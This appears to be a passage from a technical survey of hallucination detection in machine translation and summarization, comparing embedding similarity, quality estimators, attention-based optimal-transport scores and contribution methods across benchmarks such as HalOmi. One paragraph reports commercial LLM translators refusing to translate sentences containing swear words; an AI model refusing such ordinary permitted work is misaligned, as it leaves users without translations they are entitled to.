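The 2026 round brings the task closer to selective generation. According to the WMT (2026) task page, entrants can now also predict whether a segment is free of errors, so that a company could publish it without a human check. The organizers grade these predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between yes/no labels and gives a score of zero for answering "yes" every time.

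The entries vary widely in cost. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) runs GPT-4.1 mini over each translation three times and merges the errors it finds. A segment counts as error-free if no errors remain after the merge. Each pass covers several hundred thousand translations. *Pterodactyl* (2026) aims for low cost, using cheaper models and prompts to sort translations by whether they need attention.

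*Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models, reports a segment-level correlation of 0.601 and a system-level accuracy of 0.890 for chrF on the eight language pairs that WMT prioritized. The segment measure is new, so the 0.601 can't be compared with the 2025 values. Part of chrF's strength may come from the references, which WMT now produces by correcting machine translations or by generating and selecting them automatically. Such references could share a lot of wording with the outputs being tested.

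### Has anyone compared distance with the newer estimators?

The 2022 experiments by Ren and colleagues and by Darrin and colleagues still seem to be the only direct comparisons. None of the 48 systems in the WMT25 list is described as scoring a translation by its distance from training data. BERTScore and YiSi-1 use embeddings, but they compare the translation with its reference. UvA-MT is the system most similar to perplexity. It adjusts a Gemma model so that the model's average token likelihood tracks quality, and it did worse than CometKiwi.

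WMT entrants can't compute RMD as Ren and colleagues define it, because they get the texts that some 20 systems produced but not the systems' internal vectors or training data. The absence of distance scores from WMT is therefore not evidence that they perform worse than trained models. An input score would also do badly under the WMT measures, even if it were very good at identifying difficult passages. With one fixed encoder, it gives every translation of a passage the same value, as Sentinel-src does, and segment accuracy only compares translations of the same passage. The 2026 segment score also depends on differences between translations. Annotators now see several translations of a document side by side, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes.

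Darrin and colleagues did include COMET-QE in their filtering test, alongside MD. The average BLEU of the translations that each filter kept was:

| Unfamiliar text in the mixture | No filter | COMET-QE | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subject | 46.2 | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| Different language | 50.1 | 51.6 | 55.3 |

COMET-QE helped a little on new subjects. On a different language, MD gained about three times as much as COMET-QE, largely because it removed 60% of the foreign sentences while COMET-QE removed only 25%. The translator's own probabilities worked better than either method in both cases. COMET-QE dates from 2020, so a newer method such as CometKiwi or a prompted language model might do better.

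For summaries, the closest thing to an update is the 2025 study of token-level distance by Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues. The study measured quality partly with AlignScore, a faithfulness model that needs no reference and so, like Ren's entailment score, could be run on live summaries in a product. But because AlignScore was one of the quality measures, the results can't show whether distance predicts human readers' judgments better or worse than AlignScore does.

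## Comparing source and translation in a shared embedding space

The fluent but unrelated translations in the WMT25 challenge sets are an extreme kind of error called hallucination. A simple way to look for them is to embed the source and the translation with the same multilingual model and measure the distance between the two vectors.

### Kinds of hallucination

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, sort detached hallucinations by how much of the source they keep. A fully detached hallucination has nothing to do with the source. In their example, a German sentence inviting hotel guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." A strongly detached hallucination keeps some of the source. For example, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became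 a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. An oscillatory hallucination repeats words or phrases by mistake, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

Incomplete translations and wrong names don't count. A wrong name can do a lot of damage, but it is a failed attempt to translate something in the source.

### Why distance from the training data can miss them

The German sentence about the hotel rooms is ordinary travel text, and the English output is typical of a hotel review. If the translator's training data contain similar sentences, both embeddings lie close to the training data and both RMD scores are low. The error is that the English doesn't match the German, and RMD can't detect it because its separate Gaussians for inputs and outputs contain no information about which output belongs to which input.

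Output RMD can detect the copyright notice, but not a translation that is detached from its source and reads like a typical reference. Ren and colleagues had no hallucination labels, so their results don't show how often output RMD misses such translations.

Mahalanobis distance can test whether two sentences match if a single Gaussian models the vectors of both together. Littell, Larkin and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Measuring Sentence Parallelism Using Mahalanobis Distances*, their entry in a WMT task on filtering noisy sentence pairs collected from the web. They scored the pairs using distances computed from the vectors of the two sentences, without any clean parallel text.

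Suppose each sentence had a one-number embedding with mean 0 and variance 1, and the numbers for a sentence and its translation had a correlation of 0.9. In the pair (2, 2), each number alone has an MD of 4 and the pair has an MD of 4.2. In the pair (2, −2), each number alone still has an MD of 4, but the pair has an MD of 80, because a sentence with a high number rarely has a translation with a low one.

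### Sentence vectors that match across languages

A cross-lingual sentence embedding model makes the comparison simpler, because it gives a sentence and its translation nearly the same vector. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A detector flags a translation if its similarity to the source falls below a cut-off.

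LaBSE, a model from Google, learns from batches of sentence pairs. For each source sentence $x_i$, it has to pick out the true translation $y_i$ from the other translations in the batch. In one direction, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\cos(x_i,y_i)-m}}{e^{\cos(x_i,y_i)-m}+\sum_{n\neq i}e^{\cos(x_i,y_n)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $m$ is a margin that makes the task harder. Suppose the true translation has a cosine of 0.8 and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.1. Without a margin, the true translation's share of the total is 0.48. With a margin of 0.3, the share drops to 0.40 and the loss rises, so training continues to push the true and wrong translations apart.

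Meta's LASER grew out of a translation model whose encoder compresses a sentence into one vector, from which a decoder writes the translation. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) used LASER2, a later version that also trains on the cosine similarity between the vectors of matching sentences. This brings the vectors of true translations closer together, but unlike LaBSE's loss, it doesn't directly train the model to rank a true translation above wrong ones. SONAR, a newer Meta model, also compresses each sentence into one vector. Its developers built a quality estimator on it, BLASER 2.0-QE, which predicts how similar two sentences are in meaning.

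Any of these similarities needs a cut-off, and short or slangy sentences make it hard to choose. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, a multilingual dataset of annotated translations, give LaBSE similarities for some translations from English to Spanish:

| English source | Spanish output | Similarity | Annotators' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemet. | Kemet. | 1.00 | correct |
| Bye, | Hasta luego, amigo. | 0.63 | one invented word |
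| Jeez. | Dios mío. | 0.48 | correct |
| Oh | ¿Por qué no lo haces? | 0.29 | hallucination |
| a date and time | a sentence about a social security bill | 0.09 | hallucination |

A cut-off of 0.5 catches the last two but also rejects "Dios mío", a good translation of "Jeez". Raising it to 0.7 to catch the invented "amigo" would reject more good translations of this kind.

The first row shows a weakness of LaBSE. It uses the same encoder for every language, so a translation that copies its source unchanged always gets a similarity of 1. That is fine for a name like Kemet but not for a whole sentence. The German translator that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested often copied French sentences, and every copy would have scored 1. Input MD was good at detecting that the French was unlike the training data, so it works here where LaBSE similarity fails. Checking whether the output is identical to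 the input would also catch these copies.

### The German-English benchmark

Hallucinations are rare, which makes detectors hard to test. Many earlier studies provoked them by damaging the input or the training data. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins wanted ones that occurred naturally, so they trained a Transformer on two thirds of a WMT collection of 5.8 million German-English sentence pairs and had it translate the rest. Removing noisy pairs left about 1.3 million translations.

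They then applied a range of detection methods and, for each one, kept the 250 translations it scored worst plus 250 more from roughly the worst 0.4%. Professional translators judged 2,048 of the resulting 3,415 translations correct and found ordinary errors in 1,073. The other 294 were hallucinations, of which 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory. Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations and 1,044 other errors in the same data. Both papers count 1,367 flawed translations in total, so they seem to classify 29 of them differently.

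Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, tested several detectors on these translations, including their own, which measures how unusual the translator's attention to the source is. The table gives each detector's AUROC in percent, so 50 is chance, with the false positive rate at 90% recall in brackets. This rate is the share of other translations a detector wrongly flags when its cut-off is set to catch 90% of the hallucinations. The last row uses the average log-probability, which is equivalent for ranking.

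| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 91.72 (26.91) | 98.91 (0.52) | 89.72 (28.88) | 84.62 (50.26) |
| CometKiwi | 86.96 (53.61) | 87.75 (33.70) | 81.78 (42.98) | 93.04 (23.80) |
| Perplexity | 83.40 (59.02) | 95.64 (4.62) | 80.15 (65.39) | 71.10 (72.99) |

LaBSE detects fully detached hallucinations almost perfectly and is clearly better than CometKiwi on strongly detached ones, but CometKiwi is better on oscillatory ones. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues attribute LaBSE's overall lead to the training objectives. LaBSE is trained to tell a true translation from wrong ones, and a fully detached hallucination is one such wrong translation. CometKiwi is trained on more than a million annotations to reproduce human scores for all kinds of translations.

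COMET-QE has the same kind of training objective as CometKiwi but got an AUROC of only 70.15 on this benchmark. Unlike COMET-QE's, CometKiwi's training data includes scores for a dataset with many hallucinations, which may account for much of the difference.

Oscillatory hallucinations are harder for LaBSE to detect because repetition doesn't change the subject. The sentence about aporia is useless to a reader, but its vector probably stays fairly close to the source's. Human raters mark down repetition, so a model trained on their scores learns to score it lower too.

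CometKiwi's overall false positive rate of 53.61% is doubtful. By the type columns, a cut-off that flags about 43% of the other translations would already catch 90% of every type of hallucination, so the overall rate shouldn't be much higher than 43%. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) gives the same AUROC for CometKiwi but a false positive rate of 35.15%, which fits the type columns better. LaBSE does better whichever figure is right.

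Even so, LaBSE would flag about 840 translations that were correct or had lesser errors in order to catch 265 of the 294 hallucinations, so only about one alarm in four would be a hallucination. Hallucinations would be much rarer in everyday use. Earlier studies put the rate at 0.2% to 2% of translations from familiar sources, and Guerreiro, Voita and Martins expected their translator to be near the lower end. At 0.2%, 100,000 translations would contain 200 hallucinations. The benchmark's false positive rate would add about 27,000 false alarms, but the actual number should be much lower, because the benchmark contains only translations that at least one method had found suspicious.

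### Similarity against the translator's own signals

Dale and colleagues (2022) tested how well detached translations can be detected using only the translation model. Their method, ALTI+, estimates how much the source and the preceding output tokens each contributed to predicting each output token. A low average contribution from the source suggests a detached translation. They compared ALTI+ with LaBSE, LASER and XNLI. The XNLI score comes from a multilingual entailment model and multiplies the probability that the source entails the translation by the probability that the translation entails the source.

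Precision here is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations, with the cut-off set for 90% recall. All values are percentages.

| Detector | AUROC, all | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, all | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 25.9 | 70.3 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 98.7 | 24.1 | 60.4 |
| ALTI+ | 84.9 | 98.7 | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| Perplexity | 83.0 | 93.5 | 13.9 | 31.0 |
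| LASER | 79.4 | 91.2 | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 66.1 | 14.2 | 6.0 |

ALTI+ matches LaBSE on fully detached hallucinations without a second model, but it does no better than perplexity overall. LASER is much weaker than LaBSE, although both compare sentence vectors by cosine. Dale and colleagues attribute this gap to LaBSE having been trained to rank translations. LaBSE was also the only detector that put full hallucinations, partial hallucinations and other translations in clear order.

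LaBSE and LASER miss most errors other than hallucinations, because a translation with the wrong tense or a clumsy phrase has almost the same vector as a good one. LaBSE is therefore useful for detecting hallucinations but poor at grading quality. CometKiwi should be better at grading because it is trained on human scores.

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues trained a small hallucination detector on an internal signal, how much the source and output tokens contribute to each prediction. It beat quality-estimation classifiers and large pre-trained models on English-Chinese and German-English test sets.

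Similarity can also help repair a bad translation. When a translation looked suspicious, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins generated several alternatives with Monte Carlo dropout and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. The share of correct translations among the flagged sentences rose from 33% to 85%. Dale and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 source sentences, more than half of which had hallucinated translations. Choosing the alternative by LaBSE, COMET-QE or ALTI+ reduced the hallucination rate by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and LaBSE left slightly fewer hallucinations than the other two.

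### Other languages

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues also tested 7,000 Romanian-English and 7,000 Nepali-English translations. These had no hallucination labels, so the researchers counted a translation as a hallucination if at least two of its three annotators had given it the lowest score, 1 out of 100. LaBSE had an AUROC of 99.72 on Romanian, where nearly all the hallucinations were fully detached, and 92.34 on Nepali, where nearly all were oscillatory. CometKiwi scored 99.62 and 97.64, but its training data included these translations. Perplexity scored 26.38 on Nepali, much worse than chance, because the translation model usually gave higher probabilities to its loops than to its normal output. These figures are rough, since there were only 30 Nepali hallucinations.

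HalOmi covers more languages, pairing English in both directions with five that have plenty of training text (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three that have little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). Its translations come from the smallest version of NLLB-200, Meta's model for 200 languages. It also includes Spanish-Yoruba, a pair the model was not trained to translate. *OTTAWA* (2024), which tests a different kind of detector on HalOmi, counts 2,865 translations, or fewer than 200 per direction.

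HalOmi's annotators marked every invented word in the translation and every source word missing from it. They labelled a translation as a full hallucination if all but one or two words were invented, as partial if at least three were, and as word-level if one or two were. HalOmi scores a detector by the share of pairs of translations with different labels that it ranks in the right order, which equals the AUROC when there are only two labels. The averages below cover invented and missing content together.

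| Detector | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| BLASER 2.0-QE | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| LaBSE | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| XNLI | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| LASER | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| COMET-QE | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.69 | 0.67 |

XNLI drops almost to chance in the low-resource languages. LaBSE is no better than perplexity on average, but its scores vary widely, with 0.82 from English to Yoruba, 0.67 from Yoruba to English and 0.57 from Kashmiri to English. Dale and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of training data, since an external model trained on little Kashmiri can't place a Kashmiri sentence near its English translation. BLASER 2.0-QE does best, but it scored only 0.61 from Yoruba to Spanish.

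LaBSE's advantage over perplexity disappears when the task is detecting hallucinations alone. Averaged over all 18 translation directions, perplexity scored 0.79 and LaBSE 0.78, and Dale and colleagues call perplexity the most stable detector across languages. LaBSE was far ahead in the earlier ranking, which came from one German-English translator. HalOmi also uses just one translator, so neither ranking is certain to hold for other models.

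Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models still lagged behind encoder-decoder translation models on low-resource languages. This suggests that models like NLLB-200 will remain in use for the languages in which cross-lingual embeddings are weakest.

*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* also trains much smaller translators on text that NLLB-200 produced, and the smaller models could learn any hallucinations in that text.

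### Combining detectors

LaBSE misses loops and CometKiwi misses detached sentences, so using both should help. STARE, a method from Himmi and colleagues, combines detectors without hallucination labels. It rescales each detector's score using the detector's lowest and highest scores on a reference set of translations, then adds up the original scores with the rescaled values as weights.

On the German-English benchmark, combining six detectors (LaBSE, CometKiwi, COMET-QE, perplexity, ALTI+ and the attention-based detector) raised the AUROC from 91.72 for LaBSE alone to 94.12. It also lowered the false positive rate from 26.86% to 17.06%, which would cut the roughly 840 false alarms to about 530. The best set of four did slightly better than all six, with a false positive rate of 13.69%, but Himmi and colleagues found it by trying combinations on the test data, so a new dataset might favour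 a different set. The gains levelled off at about 1,000 reference translations, so the reference set can be small.

On HalOmi's ten high-resource directions, the combination of all seven detectors reached an AUROC of 91.18, against 88.77 for LaBSE alone. The three signals from inside the translator together reached 89.92 without running a second model. But at 90% recall, the false positive rate was 28.86% for perplexity alone and 28.85% for the full combination, so a product that needs that recall would gain almost nothing from adding the other six detectors.

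### Large language models as translators

The hallucinations in these benchmarks come from encoder-decoder translators. Large language models make different mistakes. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, report that some outputs at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider, are refusals, such as an apology for not translating a sentence with swear words. Others contain the translation plus a remark like "Translation into Italian:". A refusal shares little or no content with the source, so a similarity score has a fair chance of detecting it.

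Small additions are harder to detect. One English sentence said that "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" threatened world peace, and the Dutch translation attributed the program to North Korea. The addition is fluent and on topic, but it could cause political trouble. Vasileva and Sim call such cases minimally detached, and in their first experiments LaBSE did not detect them adequately. This is plausible because the vector for a whole sentence changes little when two words in twenty are new. The evidence is thin, with only 22 such cases among 197 English-Italian translations.

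Some additions are correct. A good human translator may spell out an acronym or add a word that the target language needs, so a detector that flagged every addition would penalize good translations.

Vasileva and Sim also fine-tune their quality-estimation model on synthetic examples of added text in 13 language pairs. In a separate approach, they use an alignment model to link each output word to a source word and flag any run of two or three output words without a link. This can locate a short addition that hardly moves the sentence vector, but it misses single added words by design. They also cite a 2024 study by Benkirane and colleagues, in which language models used as detectors beat BLASER 2.0-QE on HalOmi's high-resource languages and roughly matched it on the low-resource ones.

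Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, compare LaBSE with a trained detector for Sinhala-English, a pair that HalOmi doesn't cover. They had no labelled hallucinations to train on, so they created some by corrupting correct English translations. They swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with their opposites, exchanged subjects and objects, or had a translation model rewrite the sentence with high randomness. They then fine-tuned mDeBERTa-v3, a multilingual language model that reads the source and translation together, to mark the corrupted tokens.

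On held-out sentences, the trained detector had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.882 for LaBSE and 0.880 for the log-probability. Adding LaBSE to the detector with a weight of 0.1 raised the AUROC to 0.979. Many of these corruptions keep the topic and change one fact, the kind of error LaBSE is least suited to finding.

Every corruption was an edit to English text, so a detector could have learned to spot odd English without using the Sinhala. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke checked this by giving the trained detector the wrong source sentence, and its AUROC fell to 0.54. However, a version trained without any source reached 0.850, not far below LaBSE, so the synthetic errors are partly detectable from the English alone. The results may therefore overstate how well the detector would work on real mistakes.

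They also ran the detectors on translations of 1,485 sentences by each of eight systems. With a cut-off of 0.80, LaBSE flagged 25 translations by the smaller NLLB-200 model and 326 by OPUS-MT, an open translation model. The trained detector flagged 51 and 433. No one has labelled these translations by hand, so the number flagged correctly is unknown.

### Scoring a document against its summary

A summary can be compared with its article in the same way, usually within one language. But a good summary leaves out most of the article, so its vector shouldn't match the article's as closely as a translation's matches its source. A model trained to match translations isn't trained to compare summaries with articles.

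Uthus and Ni (2022) deal with this in *RISE* by training on documents and their summaries. Their dual encoder embeds the document and the summary separately and scores the pair by the similarity of the vectors. It learns to match each document with its own summary rather than with wrong ones, in a search task much like LaBSE's. Some of the wrong summaries are damaged copies of the right one, so matching the topic isn't enough. After training, the model can score a new summary against its document without a reference summary.

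Uthus and Ni report that RISE agrees with human ratings better than many earlier metrics on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. A metric like RISE should easily reject the copyright notice. The invented "Nigel Goldsmith" is harder to catch because the rest of the sentence fits the article. Catching it depends on how well the model has learned from the damaged copies to notice a wrong name.

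## Measuring how unusual the model's attention to the source is

Comparing the source and translation with LaBSE requires a second model. An encoder-decoder translator already links the two through its cross-attention weights, which determine how much each source token contributes to each output token. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues tested whether these weights look abnormal when a translation is detached from its source.

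### Source attention mass

At every step, each attention head in a decoder layer assigns the source tokens weights that add up to 1, and the layer mixes the encoder's vectors in those proportions. Guerreiro and colleagues average the weights over the heads of the last decoder layer. This gives a matrix $\Omega$ with a row for each of the $m$ output tokens and a column for each of the $n$ source tokens. The average of the rows is the source attention mass,

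$$\pi = \frac{1}{m}\,\Omega^T\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. It shows what share of the attention each source token receives over the whole translation.

Suppose a translator turns a four-token source into three tokens, with attention rows (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4). Averaging the rows gives a mass of (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), so every source token contributed to the translation. The weights must still add up to 1 when the output is a stock sentence that doesn't depend on the source. In hallucinations, most of the mass often falls on a few uninformative tokens, such as punctuation or the end-of-sequence marker. If the last source token is a full stop, the mass might then be (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.94).

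The ignored-source heuristic, an older detector, scores an output by the share of source tokens whose total attention over all output tokens is below 0.2. If the detached output has three tokens, the first three source tokens each total 0.06 and the score is 3/4. With twelve output tokens and the same weights, they each total 0.24 and the score is zero. This may be why the heuristic does badly on oscillatory hallucinations, which tend to be long.

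### Distance to even attention and to good translations

Guerreiro and colleagues replace the heuristic with a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of moving probability around until one distribution matches the other:

$$W(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,c(i,j)$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount moved from token $i$ to token $j$, and $c(i,j)$ is the cost per unit.

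Their simplest detector, Wass-to-Unif, measures the distance from the source mass to the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every source token $1/n$. Every move between two different tokens costs 1, and the distance reduces to the total variation,

$$s_{\text{unif}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi - u\rVert_1$$

The masses (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) both score 0.45, because 0.45 of the mass has to leave the heaviest token, whatever its position. The highest possible score for $n$ source tokens is $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.75 for four tokens and 0.95 for twenty, so the maximum is lower for shorter sources.

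The Wasserstein-1 distance, $W_1$, instead multiplies the attention moved by the number of positions it moves. If the surplus of 0.45 is on the first token, equal parts of 0.15 move one, two and three places, so the distance is 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.9. If it is on the second token, two parts move one place and the third moves two, so the distance is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.6.

Wass-to-Data uses $W_1$ to compare the source mass with stored masses from good translations. Guerreiro and colleagues ran the German-English translator on text held out from its training and stored the source masses of the 250,000 translations that COMET scored highest. For a new translation of $m$ tokens, the detector keeps only the stored masses from translations between $0.9m$ and $1.1m$ tokens long. If more than 1,000 remain, it draws 1,000 at random. The score is the average distance to the four closest:

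$$s_{\text{data}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r\in S} W_1(\pi, r)$$

where $S$ contains those four masses.

The length filter raised the AUROC from 80.65 to 84.20. Besides making the comparison fair, it leads to high scores for translations that are much too long for their source. Suppose the model loops and translates a ten-token sentence into 60 tokens. The filter selects good translations of about 60 tokens, whose sources are usually about as long. If attention were even in both cases, the mass would cover positions 1 to 10 for the loop and 1 to 60 for the good translations, and $W_1$ would be 25.

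The third detector, Wass-Combo, chooses between the two scores:

$$s_{\text{combo}} = \begin{cases}\tilde{s}_{\text{unif}} & \text{if } s_{\text{unif}} > \tau\\ s_{\text{data}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The tilde marks a score rescaled to the range of the Wass-to-Data scores. The threshold $\tau$ is the 99.9th percentile of the Wass-to-Unif scores on the stored good translations, so only about one in a thousand of them has attention concentrated enough to exceed it.

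### Results on the German-English benchmark

The table gives percentages for the same translations on which Guerreiro and colleagues tested LaBSE and CometKiwi. The log-probability row matches the earlier perplexity row because the two measures rank outputs identically.

| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | False positives at 90% recall | AUROC, fully detached | AUROC, oscillatory | AUROC, strongly detached |
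|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored-source heuristic | 79.36 | 72.83 | 95.76 | 59.53 | 77.42 |
| Log-probability | 83.40 | 59.02 | 95.64 | 71.10 | 80.15 |
| Wass-to-Unif | 80.37 | 72.22 | 96.35 | 69.75 | 72.19 |
| Wass-to-Data | 84.20 | 48.15 | 88.24 | 87.80 | 77.60 |
| Wass-Combo | 87.17 | 47.56 | 96.57 | 85.74 | 78.89 |

Wass-to-Unif detects fully detached hallucinations much better than Wass-to-Data, but Wass-to-Data is better at detecting loops, so combining them helps. Wass-Combo also beats LaBSE on loops (85.74 against 84.62), but it is slightly worse than plain log-probability on strongly detached hallucinations. Overall, Wass-Combo would still raise about 1,480 false alarms to catch 265 hallucinations, compared with about 840 for LaBSE.

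Some of the lead over log-probability may come from the choice of threshold. Guerreiro and colleagues tried four percentiles for $\tau$ and got AUROCs from 84.69 to 87.17. Their main results use the 99.9th percentile, which gave the highest AUROC.

In the paper's analysis, the attention measure misses two kinds of error. The first is an exact copy of the source. Its attention is almost diagonal, with one source token per output token, so it looks like that of a careful translation. LaBSE misses copies too. The second is mild repetition, as in "Everywhere flexible and unmistakable in design and design."

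For Romanian-English and Nepali-English, the AUROCs of Wass-Combo were 98.75 and 90.16, against 91.97 and 26.38 for log-probability.

Comparing against stored data takes most of the computing time. On ordinary processors, Wass-to-Unif scored the whole German-English benchmark in under half a second, while Wass-to-Data took just over four minutes.

### A different norm from RMD

Like RMD, Wass-to-Data measures how far a new case is from stored examples. It is most similar to the nearest-neighbour score, since it averages the distances to a few neighbours and doesn't fit a Gaussian. Its reference examples are the translator's own good outputs on text outside its training data, rather than the training data that RMD uses.

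The source mass also depends on the source and the output together, so the model's attention can be abnormal for the invented hotel review about the friendly staff even if RMD does not detect it. When the model faithfully translates an unfamiliar text, its attention may be normal.

Restricting the reference set to good translations improves detection only slightly. Guerreiro and colleagues got an AUROC of 84.20 with the quality filter and 83.27 when they stored masses from translations of any quality. Hallucinations are so rare that an unfiltered sample contains few of them, and other mistranslations seem to have normal attention. A company could therefore build the reference set from source-language text alone, without reference translations.

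### Does it work on other translators?

On HalOmi, the attention detector was close to chance at detecting hallucinations. *OTTAWA* reports an average of 0.53 over the 18 translation directions. The result for German-English was 0.65, far below the 0.87 on the earlier benchmark for the same language pair. Dale and colleagues take this as a warning against treating attention as evidence of what the model used. The detector did better on omissions, with an average of 0.70, which makes sense because a translation that skips half the sentence should leave many source tokens with little attention.

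The two benchmarks differ in their translators, their texts and the way they grade severity, so the HalOmi results don't show which difference matters. One cause may be repetition in the first benchmark. Vasileva and Sim noticed that the sentence about the friendly staff appears 104 times among the 380 examples they drew from its hallucination categories. Since the benchmark has fewer than 130 fully detached hallucinations, this sentence probably makes up most of them. An AUROC of 96 on that category may therefore mainly measure how well a detector recognizes one recurring failure of one model.

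### Contribution instead of attention

An attention weight is a source vector's share of the mixture, but it doesn't measure how much that vector changes the result, since a large weight on a near-zero vector adds almost nothing. ALTI+, from *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), estimates how much each vector contributes and traces these contributions back through the layers. Suppose that in the last layer an output token's vector takes 40% from the source and 60% from its own state in the layer below, and that this state was half source and half earlier output. The total source contribution is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

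The paper tested this on hallucinations provoked by adding an unknown-word token to the start of the output. A translation counted as a hallucination if its BLEU was at least 20 without the token and at most 3 with it. During these hallucinations, the model largely ignored the source.

On natural hallucinations, ALTI+ complements Wass-Combo. Guerreiro and colleagues found that ALTI+ scored higher on fully detached hallucinations (98.21 against 96.57) but lower on strongly detached ones (73.77 against 78.89) and on loops (71.39 against 85.74). Dale and colleagues suggest that this is because ALTI+ averages the source contribution over all output tokens, so it works best when most tokens are invented. On HalOmi, ALTI+ averaged 0.75 for hallucinations, far above the attention detector.

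For omissions, Dale and colleagues reversed the calculation and averaged how much each source token contributed to the output. This version scored 0.77 on omissions but only 0.57 on hallucinations.

The total contribution also ignores how attention moves through the source sentence during a good translation. Xu and colleagues found that when a model hallucinates, source contributions stay roughly the same from one step to the next and are disproportionately high at the beginning of the source.

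### All the layers, and summaries

Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, examined all six decoder layers on the same German-English benchmark. They also changed the measure, computing $W_1$ to the uniform distribution at every output step and then averaging the distances.

On fully detached hallucinations, this score had an AUROC of 0.946 in the third layer but only 0.750 in the last, the layer that Guerreiro and colleagues used with much more success. The order of averaging probably explains the difference. If a good translation attends sharply to a different source token at each step, its attention is concentrated at every step but even across the source when averaged over all steps. In the last layer, where attention is sharpest, only the averaged attention distinguishes this from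 a decoder that stays on one token. According to the method section, low concentration signals a hallucination, but mean concentration was higher for hallucinations (0.296) than for correct translations (0.249).

Onyshchuk and colleagues add a score called routing consistency, which is the negative entropy of the most attended source tokens across steps. If these are spread evenly over four tokens, the score is −log 4, or about −1.39. If the same token is the most attended at every step, the score is 0. Averaged over layers, routing consistency reached an AUROC of 0.957 on fully detached hallucinations, the highest of their scores, but 0.508 on repetitions. The recurring hotel sentence raises the same doubt about the 0.957.

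Onyshchuk and colleagues also tested the approach on news summaries, using the attention of the encoder-decoder model T5 to classify each summary as faithful or unfaithful to its article. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful summaries classified correctly, was 57.4%, where guessing gives 50%. MiniCheck, a model trained to check facts, got 72.1%. The 57.4% is an optimistic estimate because the researchers chose the classification cut-off on the evaluation data.

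Their explanation is that an unfaithful summarizer can attend to the right words and still misstate them. The invented name "Nigel Goldsmith" would be an example if the model attended to the politician's real name while writing it. A good summary also leaves out most of the article, so concentrated attention is a weaker warning sign than in translation.

### Aligning words without the translator

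*OTTAWA* keeps optimal transport but doesn't need access to the translator. It embeds the words of both sentences with LaBSE and finds the matching with the smallest total cosine distance. Ordinary aligners are built to find a partner for nearly every word, so they may match "cat" to "dog" when the translation is wrong. *OTTAWA* adds an empty word that can take any number of matches. Its distance from every other word is set to the median distance between source and output words (or a lower bound, if that is higher). If the median is 0.7, an output word at a distance of 0.3 from a source word will normally match it, and an output word at 0.9 from every source word will match the empty word.

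The hallucination score combines the share of words without a partner with the amount of probability sent to the empty word. The printed formula for the share counts the words with a partner instead, which contradicts the text and is presumably an error.

*OTTAWA* averaged 0.79 on HalOmi's hallucinations, against 0.78 for LaBSE's sentence similarity and 0.83 for BLASER 2.0-QE. It led in the high-resource languages with 0.91, but scored only 0.67 in the low-resource ones, where LaBSE's embeddings are weak. Standard optimal transport on the same embeddings, without the empty word, averaged 0.72. *OTTAWA* also scored 0.79 on omissions and can usually distinguish them from hallucinations, which a single similarity score can't do. ALTI was better at locating individual wrong words, with 0.78 against 0.70.

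### Models without cross-attention

A decoder-only model has no cross-attention. Its self-attention spreads over a single sequence containing the instructions, the source and the output so far, so the source mass has no direct counterpart.

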